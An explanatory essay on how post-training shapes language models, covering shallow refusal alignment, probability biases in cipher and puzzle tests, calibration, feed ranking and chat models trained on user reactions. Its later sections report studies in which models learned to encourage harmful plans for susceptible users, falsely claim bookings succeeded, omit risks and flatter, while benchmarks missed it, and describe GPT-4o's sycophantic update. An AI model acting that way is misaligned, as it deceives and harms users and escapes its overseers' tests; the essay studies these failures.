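A finished model tends to differ most from its base model at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues found this for chat models, and the Qwen team found it for mathematics, with a smaller rise near the end. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in refusals. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and computed the KL divergence between finished and base models at each token, for Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

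The finished Llama model began about 96% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Other openings worked less well, leaving up to about 16% of replies harmful. The base models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Post-training could therefore get most of the desired behaviour by changing only the opening.

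Under the exact formula for the ideal trained model, the probabilities of later tokens would also change. If the reward is higher for an answer that starts badly and then turns back than for one that carries on, turning back becomes more likely at every point. Qi and colleagues explain why real training doesn't achieve this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful content and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all the model's own answers open with a refusal, it has almost no other openings to learn from. The protection is therefore weak when something makes an answer begin another way.

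*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that preference training can affect tokens further into an answer when developers present the training pairs in stages. It compares this staged version of DPO with standard DPO by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

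### Correct answers that are unlikely text

Some tasks have a single correct answer that anyone can work out by following a rule. If a model does better when that answer happens to be likely text, its sense of what people usually write must be interfering with the rule. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this idea to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.)

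Their main example is a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by replacing words with grammatical but improbable ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the least likely versions, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences. Decoding works letter by letter, so all three versions should be equally hard. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the least likely ones. When the task was to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely outputs and 53% for the least likely ones.

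GPT-4's mistakes often moved towards more ordinary text. For example, it decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence).

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every sentence but the right one, and the second would make no difference. If its knowledge is imperfect, the second factor can outweigh the first. Suppose the first factor favours the correct sentence over a similar but wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the correct one to appear in English text. The model then favours the wrong sentence by 10 to 1.

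The frequency of the task also matters. GPT-4 was better at shifting letters by 13 places than by 2, although the two ciphers are equally simple. The 13-place cipher is about 60 times as common in internet text, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. The probability of the input had a weaker effect than the probability of the correct output.

These tests used only finished models. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because pretraining is much longer and, they suppose, shapes a model more. The results show that post-training had not removed a bias one would expect from pretraining. Without the base models' scores, the results can't show whether SFT or preference training weakened or strengthened that bias.

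A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Task frequency mattered much less than it had for earlier models. Forming acronyms from second letters instead of first made almost no difference to accuracy (99.9% against 100%), but it took far more reasoning. On harder versions of the sorting and cipher tasks, accuracy was again lower for the rarer variants.

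*CipherBank* (2025) found a similar weakness in a larger set of ciphers. Models sometimes decoded part of a message and filled in the rest with words that fitted the context, including synonyms of the right word. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.17 to 25.08 and o1-mini's from 24.25 to 5.83.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted them. Random strings give no evidence for any particular shift, so only the prior in the formula above affects the answer. They estimated this prior from the log-probabilities of the 26 possible shifts over many strings. None of the models treated the shifts as equally likely. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, which may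 reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of three, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. All three were instruction-tuned versions, so these priors could combine the effects of pretraining and later training.

### Familiar puzzles with changed answers

Recent tests often use well-known puzzles with a small change that makes the famous answer wrong. The correct answer is usually ordinary text, and is unlikely only because a different answer almost always follows this kind of question.

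Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. Across 30 such pairs, the models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly. A hundred people showed the reverse pattern, with 50.5% correct on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

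The models could complete up to 43% of the real riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This points to recall of pretraining text more specifically than the difference in averages does. The drop in accuracy varied between models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 91% of all the questions correctly.

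None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which probably matters a lot. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised classic probability puzzles, and models that did not reason step by step did worst. Several models also recommended switching doors in a version of the Monty Hall game-show problem where staying is correct. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles. Prompts that asked for careful thinking reliably improved accuracy, but it remained lower than on the original puzzles. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and may make such mistakes less often.

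### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a 70% probability. Next-token training encourages this. Suppose a model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.7, but only 60% of them match the text it is learning from. If there are only two possible answers, its average loss is

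−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards the accurate figure.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison does not show which stage of post-training caused the increase.

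One token can stand for the whole answer to a multiple-choice question, but a model can word the same answer to an open question in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

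Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The researchers also tested one line of models at each stage of training, starting with the base model Mistral 7B. Calibration stayed fairly good after SFT but not after DPO. This comparison is the most useful for separating the effects of the stages, although it covers only one line of models.

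The difference fits the training objectives. SFT keeps the next-token loss, which penalises misplaced confidence. Preference training can make a model overconfident because it multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds, and a small β exaggerates the raters' odds. Suppose the base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, that answer is right on 70% of such questions, and 70% of raters prefer it. The ideal trained model gives it a probability of 84% at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, but the answer is still right on 70% of the questions.

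Reasoning can disturb calibration even without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that next-token training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. On a hard mathematics problem, it often can't. The base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in well under 100% of samples. As a check, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict models' final answers directly from the question. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way tended to be better calibrated.

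Once a model has written its reasoning, the probability of the final token is a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate the strength of emotions in videos on a scale from 1 to 5. With thinking turned on, all three reasoning models gave their chosen rating a probability close to 1. This is probably because the reasoning already contained the rating, and the final token only repeated it. Sampling the whole reasoning process several times, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

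Users more often see confidence that a model states in words. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the quality of stated uncertainty depended more on a model's capability than on how much reasoning it did. High capability does not guarantee accurate estimates, however. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling mathematical conjectures. The estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance, so the study could not test estimates below 50%. Neither study compares a model with its own base version, so neither shows whether post-training caused the errors.

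## How preference training differs from engagement optimisation in recommender systems

In both preference training and recommender systems, developers train a network to predict human responses and then favour whatever it scores highly. But the recommender systems behind social media feeds and video sites learn mainly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits, and they choose among items that already exist.

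### How a feed ranks posts

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) puts the number of new posts on X, formerly Twitter, at about 400 million a day, while a user reads only a few hundred. That paper describes how recommenders therefore work in stages. Retrieval quickly picks out a set of candidates. A ranking model then predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, and the software sorts the candidates by a weighted sum:

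score(user, post) = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The company's staff choose the weights, which are negative for signs of dislike, such as marking a post "not interested". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call such a weighted sum typical in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Full systems often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

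X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed. The feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a retrieval model that searches a global pool. Phoenix, a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1, then predicts how likely the user is to take each action, such as liking or replying to a post. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that a release on 13 August 2026 added the working weights for these actions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), the scoring formula had about sixty terms, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

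These weights multiply predicted probabilities. A post gains 0.2 points from a predicted 1% chance that the user will copy its link, whether or not the user copies it. *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the release, notes that X did not publish Phoenix's trained parameters. Outsiders therefore know the weight on a predicted reply but not the probability the live model assigns to one.

Since the feed sorts by score, only the ratios between weights matter. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reported in early December 2026 that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Relative to likes, the penalty shrank, because the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" used to cancel 86 predicted likes and now cancels 79. The penalty grew relative to copied links, whose weight is still 20. Doubling every weight would leave the feed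 unchanged, whereas doubling every reward in preference training has the same effect as halving β.

### Three posts in two orders

Suppose a feed has three candidates for one user, with the invented probabilities below. The engagement score uses the four August weights and leaves out the other terms.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | "Not interested" | Engagement score | Preference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
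| A demand to ban cyclists from main roads | 2% | 8% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.39 | 0 |
| How to mend a puncture | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 1.0 |

For the last column, suppose people from the same circle of friends compare the posts in pairs and say which they would rather see. Eighty per cent prefer the repair guide to the demand, 73% prefer the photo to the demand, and 60% prefer the guide to the photo. The Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into the scores shown.

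The guide ranks above the photo in both orders, but the demand moves from first place to last. Predicted replies contribute 0.40 points to the demand's engagement score, more than its final total, and the formula counts angry and grateful replies equally. The demand would also lose its lead and fall to last place if its predicted chance of "not interested" rose from 0.5% to just over 1%, so a lot depends on how well the model predicts a rare event. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

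X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, the feed does not count their predicted replies. Mick thinks the rule is in use but could not confirm this from the public code. In the example, the label would lower the demand's score to slightly below zero and produce the same order as the comparisons. An engagement formula can therefore match a preference ranking if its designers know which actions are misleading.

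The example favours preference ranking because the people making the comparisons knew the friend in the photo. Hired raters who didn't know the friend would probably rank the photo last, and a single reward model fitted to their choices would rank it last for everyone.

### The two methods point by point

| | Ordinary engagement ranking | Usual preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it ranks | Existing posts or videos | Answers the model generates |
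| Evidence | Logged behaviour | Deliberate comparisons |
| Who supplies it | The people who use the feed | Mostly hired raters or other models |
| Scores | Different for each user | The same for all users |
| Time span | A long series of visits | Usually one answer |
| Updating | Continual | Separate training rounds |
| Pull towards a reference model | No direct counterpart | The KL penalty, or DPO's reference model |

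Engagement logs are large and cheap to collect, and they come from the people who use the feed, whereas OpenAI's 40 contractors made judgements on behalf of everyone who would use InstructGPT. But logs only record responses to posts the feed showed, and a user may scroll past a post because they dislike it, are distracted or have seen it before. On many platforms, a small fraction of users also produces most of the engagement. Comparing two answers avoids some of these problems, because the rater sees both and has to choose.

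Personal scores matter most where people disagree. Preference training with a reward model shared by all users tends, at a small β, to give nearly every user the majority's choice. Engagement data has an advantage here, because a feed can use it to show the minority what they like, provided their behaviour reveals it.

A platform's main goal is usually to keep people coming back, but this goal is too general to determine which post to show next. Cunningham and colleagues describe several layers between the goal and the ranking weights at the bottom. Companies track daily users, teams measure the effects of their changes over 6 to 12 months against a group of users who do not get them, and launch experiments run for a week or two. Platforms would like to choose weights that maximise long-term retention, but they can run only a few of the experiments this would need, and ordinary logs mix the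 effects of ranking with differences between users.

YouTube's history shows why the time span of the reward matters. In 2012, it switched from maximising clicks to maximising both clicks and watch time, and it reported fewer clicks at first but higher retention later. Preference training usually gives the reward when the answer ends. This doesn't directly encourage the model to make the user return tomorrow, but it also doesn't account for advice that turns out badly next month.

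A feed's ranking system is updated continually, so today's ranking determines which user responses it can learn from tomorrow. People also often change the ranking formula. X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes frequent changes as normal for platforms. In preference training, by contrast, the language model usually trains against a reward model that stays fixed until the next round of comparisons.

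In preference training, an answer that is unlikely under the reference model needs extra reward to overtake a more likely one. The engagement formula has no equivalent term, so a post that scores 0.001 higher than another is shown first, however unusual it is. Some feeds limit how many posts they show from one author, but this only varies the results and doesn't keep the ranker close to an earlier version of itself.

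### Is retrieval the recommender's base model?

Candidate retrieval could be compared to the base model, because both determine what the later step has to work with. The comparison fits best-of-N sampling well, with the ranker corresponding to the reward model. The ranker cannot show a post that retrieval missed, just as best-of-N cannot return an answer that the language model never sampled.

It fits preference training less well. In the basic two-stage design, retrieval does not affect a post's ranking once the post becomes a candidate, whereas an answer's reference probability still affects the final ranking. X's system does not follow that design exactly, because where a post comes from can affect its score. *What's missing* lists a "stranger tax" and a bonus for small accounts among the published adjustments. But these are fixed corrections for broad groups of posts and don't measure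 how likely each post was to begin with.

The analogy also misplaces human judgement. Base models learn from text of every quality, and most of the deliberate human judgement comes later. On X, part of the candidate pool already reflects a deliberate choice, because users decide whom to follow. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared the values each user professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a language model detected in posts. The average rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, and −0.15 for the values that the ranking made more prominent among those posts. So the candidates matched people's stated values better than the ranking did, which is roughly the reverse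 of what the analogy suggests.

Candidate pools also change in response to the ranking. If angry posts reach more people, some users will write more of them. People also tend to follow accounts the feed has already shown them. A reference model, by contrast, stays fixed during a round of preference training.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

The example of the cycling posts assumed that engagement and stated preference diverge. The best direct test of this on a working feed is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person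 followed. Around that time, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For every tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about tweets they considered political. The team had preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD).

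| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also selected political tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets it selected (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD).

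An advantage of 0.06 SD is tiny. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a random tweet from Twitter's ranking above a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or about 45% for political tweets. The ranking's advantage was much clearer in users' behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day.

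Readers in the study liked what engagement ranking selected very slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less. The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers less angry, sad and anxious, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back in a good mood. Instead, readers reported more of all three emotions, and also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated most welcome. It contained less anger, more happiness and less partisanship than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side became rarer, while those hostile to the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

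People's deliberate judgements were therefore biased too, towards agreement, and sycophancy research has found a similar bias in what raters reward. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This analysis was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. A platform would have many more to choose from, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

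The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. They rated tweets one at a time instead of comparing pairs, so the results are about stated preferences in general, not the comparisons used to train reward models. The study also cannot show what happens when writers adapt to either kind of ranking over several years.

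Replies are a plausible source of the gap. In the later study by Epstein and colleagues, the values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own, at 0.22 to 0.41 on average. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. X's older published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to object, a ranker that learns from replies will show them more posts they object to. The ranking was also further from Democrats' values (−0.23) than from Republicans' (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

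The behavioural evidence is thin. It covers 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% were replies, or about 65 if that share applies to the same set. The researchers say the feedback loop still needs a causal test. Values are also an imperfect guide to reading preferences, since someone who values caring for others may well want to read about a war.

### Adding surveys and quality scores

Platforms have known about this gap for years and have tried to correct for it. They give some weight to quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, and to users' survey answers about particular posts. Paid raters supply some quality scores, as they do for Google's search results, and classifiers trained on human labels supply others. A feed can therefore contain a component quite similar to a reward model.

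Cunningham and colleagues gathered public evidence on what such changes do. In three cases, the early effect on engagement differed from the later one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demotes "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
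| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

These cases suggest that some of the conflict between engagement and quality is a conflict between immediate and long-term engagement. They come from company statements and leaked documents, and companies have more reason to publicise a success than a quality measure that permanently lost them users. The cases therefore show that improving quality can increase long-term engagement, but not how often this happens.

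Surveys reach only a small sample of users, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube described such a system in a 2019 paper, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about particular posts. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Many also give almost anything a four or five out of five.

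Even a weak prediction can change a feed when it is applied to billions of views. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, using a prediction of whether users would call a political post worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In another test, Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict which posts users would dislike. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

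It is less clear whether surveys help a platform keep its users. Several companies told the workshop that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Ranking changes also usually have no measurable effect on people's lives. Over one to six months, effects on well-being or political polarisation have typically been below 0.05 standard deviations, although experiments on individual users do not measure a platform's effects on society as a whole.

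Workshop participants also reported that posts with high predicted engagement often had low quality scores, but the posts in a feed are a poor sample for checking this. If a feed shows only posts with high quality or high predicted engagement, every low-quality post in it must have high predicted engagement. Quality and predicted engagement will then seem opposed in the feed even if they are unrelated among all posts. Comparisons with chronological feeds don't isolate the effect of engagement either, because real rankings already include quality terms. When researchers gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, but because of those quality terms, this does not mean that engagement by itself favours trustworthy sources.

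### A difference of degree?

Preference training and engagement ranking arguably differ less than their names suggest. A rater's approval is also a short-term proxy, since it reflects how an answer looked after a few minutes of reading. That is closer to a considered "like" than to evidence that the answer helped. Raters sometimes prefer a confidently wrong answer, and optimising too hard for their predicted approval makes answers worse. YouTube had a similar problem with clicks, which measured how attractive a video looked before viewers had watched it.

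Recommenders can also learn from comparisons. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender with a reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss. A "teacher" compares two stretches of 100 past recommendations and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active. The reward model scores each recommendation, and the difference between the two stretches' total scores should predict the teacher's choice.

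Comparing how often users return gets around a problem with long-term goals. Nobody can tell which of 100 videos brought a user back the next day, but it is easy to see which user came back more often. The reward model then has to divide the credit among the videos.

The data covered about 100,000 users of a short-video app and more than 25 million recommendations. The researchers built 20,000 comparisons and tested the trained recommender on the records of other users. It scored 21% higher than the best alternative on visit length and 55% higher on visit frequency. These scores are estimates from old logs, since no live users saw its recommendations. A recommender scores higher under this method if it would probably have repeated the choices made in successful visits.

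In PrefRec, a script made the comparisons, despite the "human preferences" in the paper's full title. The script preferred whichever stretch of user behaviour had larger increases in activity, so the reward model learned to predict engagement. Whether a signal is deliberate therefore depends on who judges and what they try to judge, rather than on the pairwise format. A feed that learns from surveys uses more considered judgement than PrefRec does, even if nobody compares two posts.

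PrefRec also had the problem that the KL penalty addresses in language models. The simplest version of the method performed poorly. Xue and colleagues suggest this was probably because the recommender chose items unlike those in its data, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. They instead estimated future rewards from the choices in the logs, giving extra weight to the better ones. Two of the alternative methods they tested explicitly keep a recommender near its logged behaviour, which is a partial counterpart to using a reference model. On the length of visits, these scored 0.325 and 0.314, about the same as simply imitating the logs (0.320), while PrefRec scored 0.423. In this test, keeping a recommender near its past behaviour limited how much it could improve on that behaviour.

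The argument that preference training and engagement optimisation differ only in degree is convincing for the human signal, which ranges from reflex clicks through surveys to careful comparisons, but weaker for what the system does with that signal. A feed that rewards replies can promote a provocative post only if someone has written one. A language model with the same reward, such as a chat model trained on its users' reactions, could write a new provocation for each user. The only direct restraint in its objective would be the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

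## Deployed chat models trained on users' reactions

Users of a chat service react to its answers by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, asking for a different answer, continuing the conversation or leaving, and sometimes coming back the next day. A company can train a reward model on these reactions instead of on raters' comparisons. This is still preference training, but the reward now measures engagement.

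### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its researchers describe an early experiment on the app's users in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They trained small reward models on the app's logs to predict what a user would do after a reply. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generated four candidate replies and the user received the one a reward model scored highest. This method did not require retraining the chatbot.

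The experiment compared three reward models, each tested on its own group of new users, with a chatbot that had no reward model. The table gives the relative changes over 30 days. The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
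| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so different kinds of engagement can favour different replies. Requests for another reply better predicted which users would return, perhaps because they are closer to a deliberate judgement. A user who makes one has usually read the first reply and rejected it.

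Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least two stars increased conversation length by 8.7%. This suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

Best-of-four sampling is a mild form of optimisation, and the researchers judged success only by engagement. Their results show that selecting responses for users' reactions brings people back, but not whether they were better informed or better off.

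### Training on heart reactions

Meta went further and changed the language model itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot were probably more likely both to give hearts and to return.

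Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict heart reactions from users, then combined it with two ordinary reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the same way, with a KL penalty, changing only the weight on the heart-reaction model. It then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

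| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users. Safety scores also fell for both versions trained on hearts. The paper's summary reports the gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

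The replies became more cheerful, and the gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye for no reason, in some cases after every message. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. If that ratio held during the trial, the extra goodbyes explain only about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point gain, so most of it must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

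Chai and Meta both optimised for engagement, but Chai's reward for continued conversation favoured replies that kept people talking, while Meta's reward led the model to end conversations and ask about half as many follow-up questions. Knowing that a company optimised for engagement is therefore not enough to predict what its model will learn.

This comparison is the cleanest evidence from a deployed system that a reward based on users' reactions changes a model's behaviour, because the three versions differed in only one respect. The 95% interval for the middle version runs from about 1% to 19%, and even that may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

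### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

An average over a million prompts can hide what happens to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this risk with simulated users, since training a model to manipulate real people would be unethical. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model generated the users' ratings of its replies. They then trained it with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and repeated the process with the updated model.

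| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
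| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. They also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful plans. The model learned to encourage the harmful plans of the 2% and to behave well with everyone else. It could distinguish the two groups because the prompt included background on each user, which made the 2% seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result does not depend on these exact descriptions.

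This is unsurprising given the formula for the ideal trained model. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply earns a reward of +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, the average reward is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training suppresses the reply. If the prompt reveals the user's group, the formula applies to each prompt separately, and the harmful reply earns +1 on every prompt from a susceptible user. A smaller group gives the model fewer chances to learn from it but doesn't change the optimum. Models usually have no information about the hired raters who will judge their answers, so they can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

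Standard tests often missed the change. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often stayed about the same when all users rewarded bad behaviour, and they matched the original model's when only 2% did. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. GPT-4o-mini was also used to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

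The experiment shows what training can do when users reward these behaviours, but not how many real people would reward them, because the researchers prompted the simulated users to do so. The results also mean that a good average rating from users is weak evidence that a model treats all of them well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

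OpenAI first explained the sycophancy of its April update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

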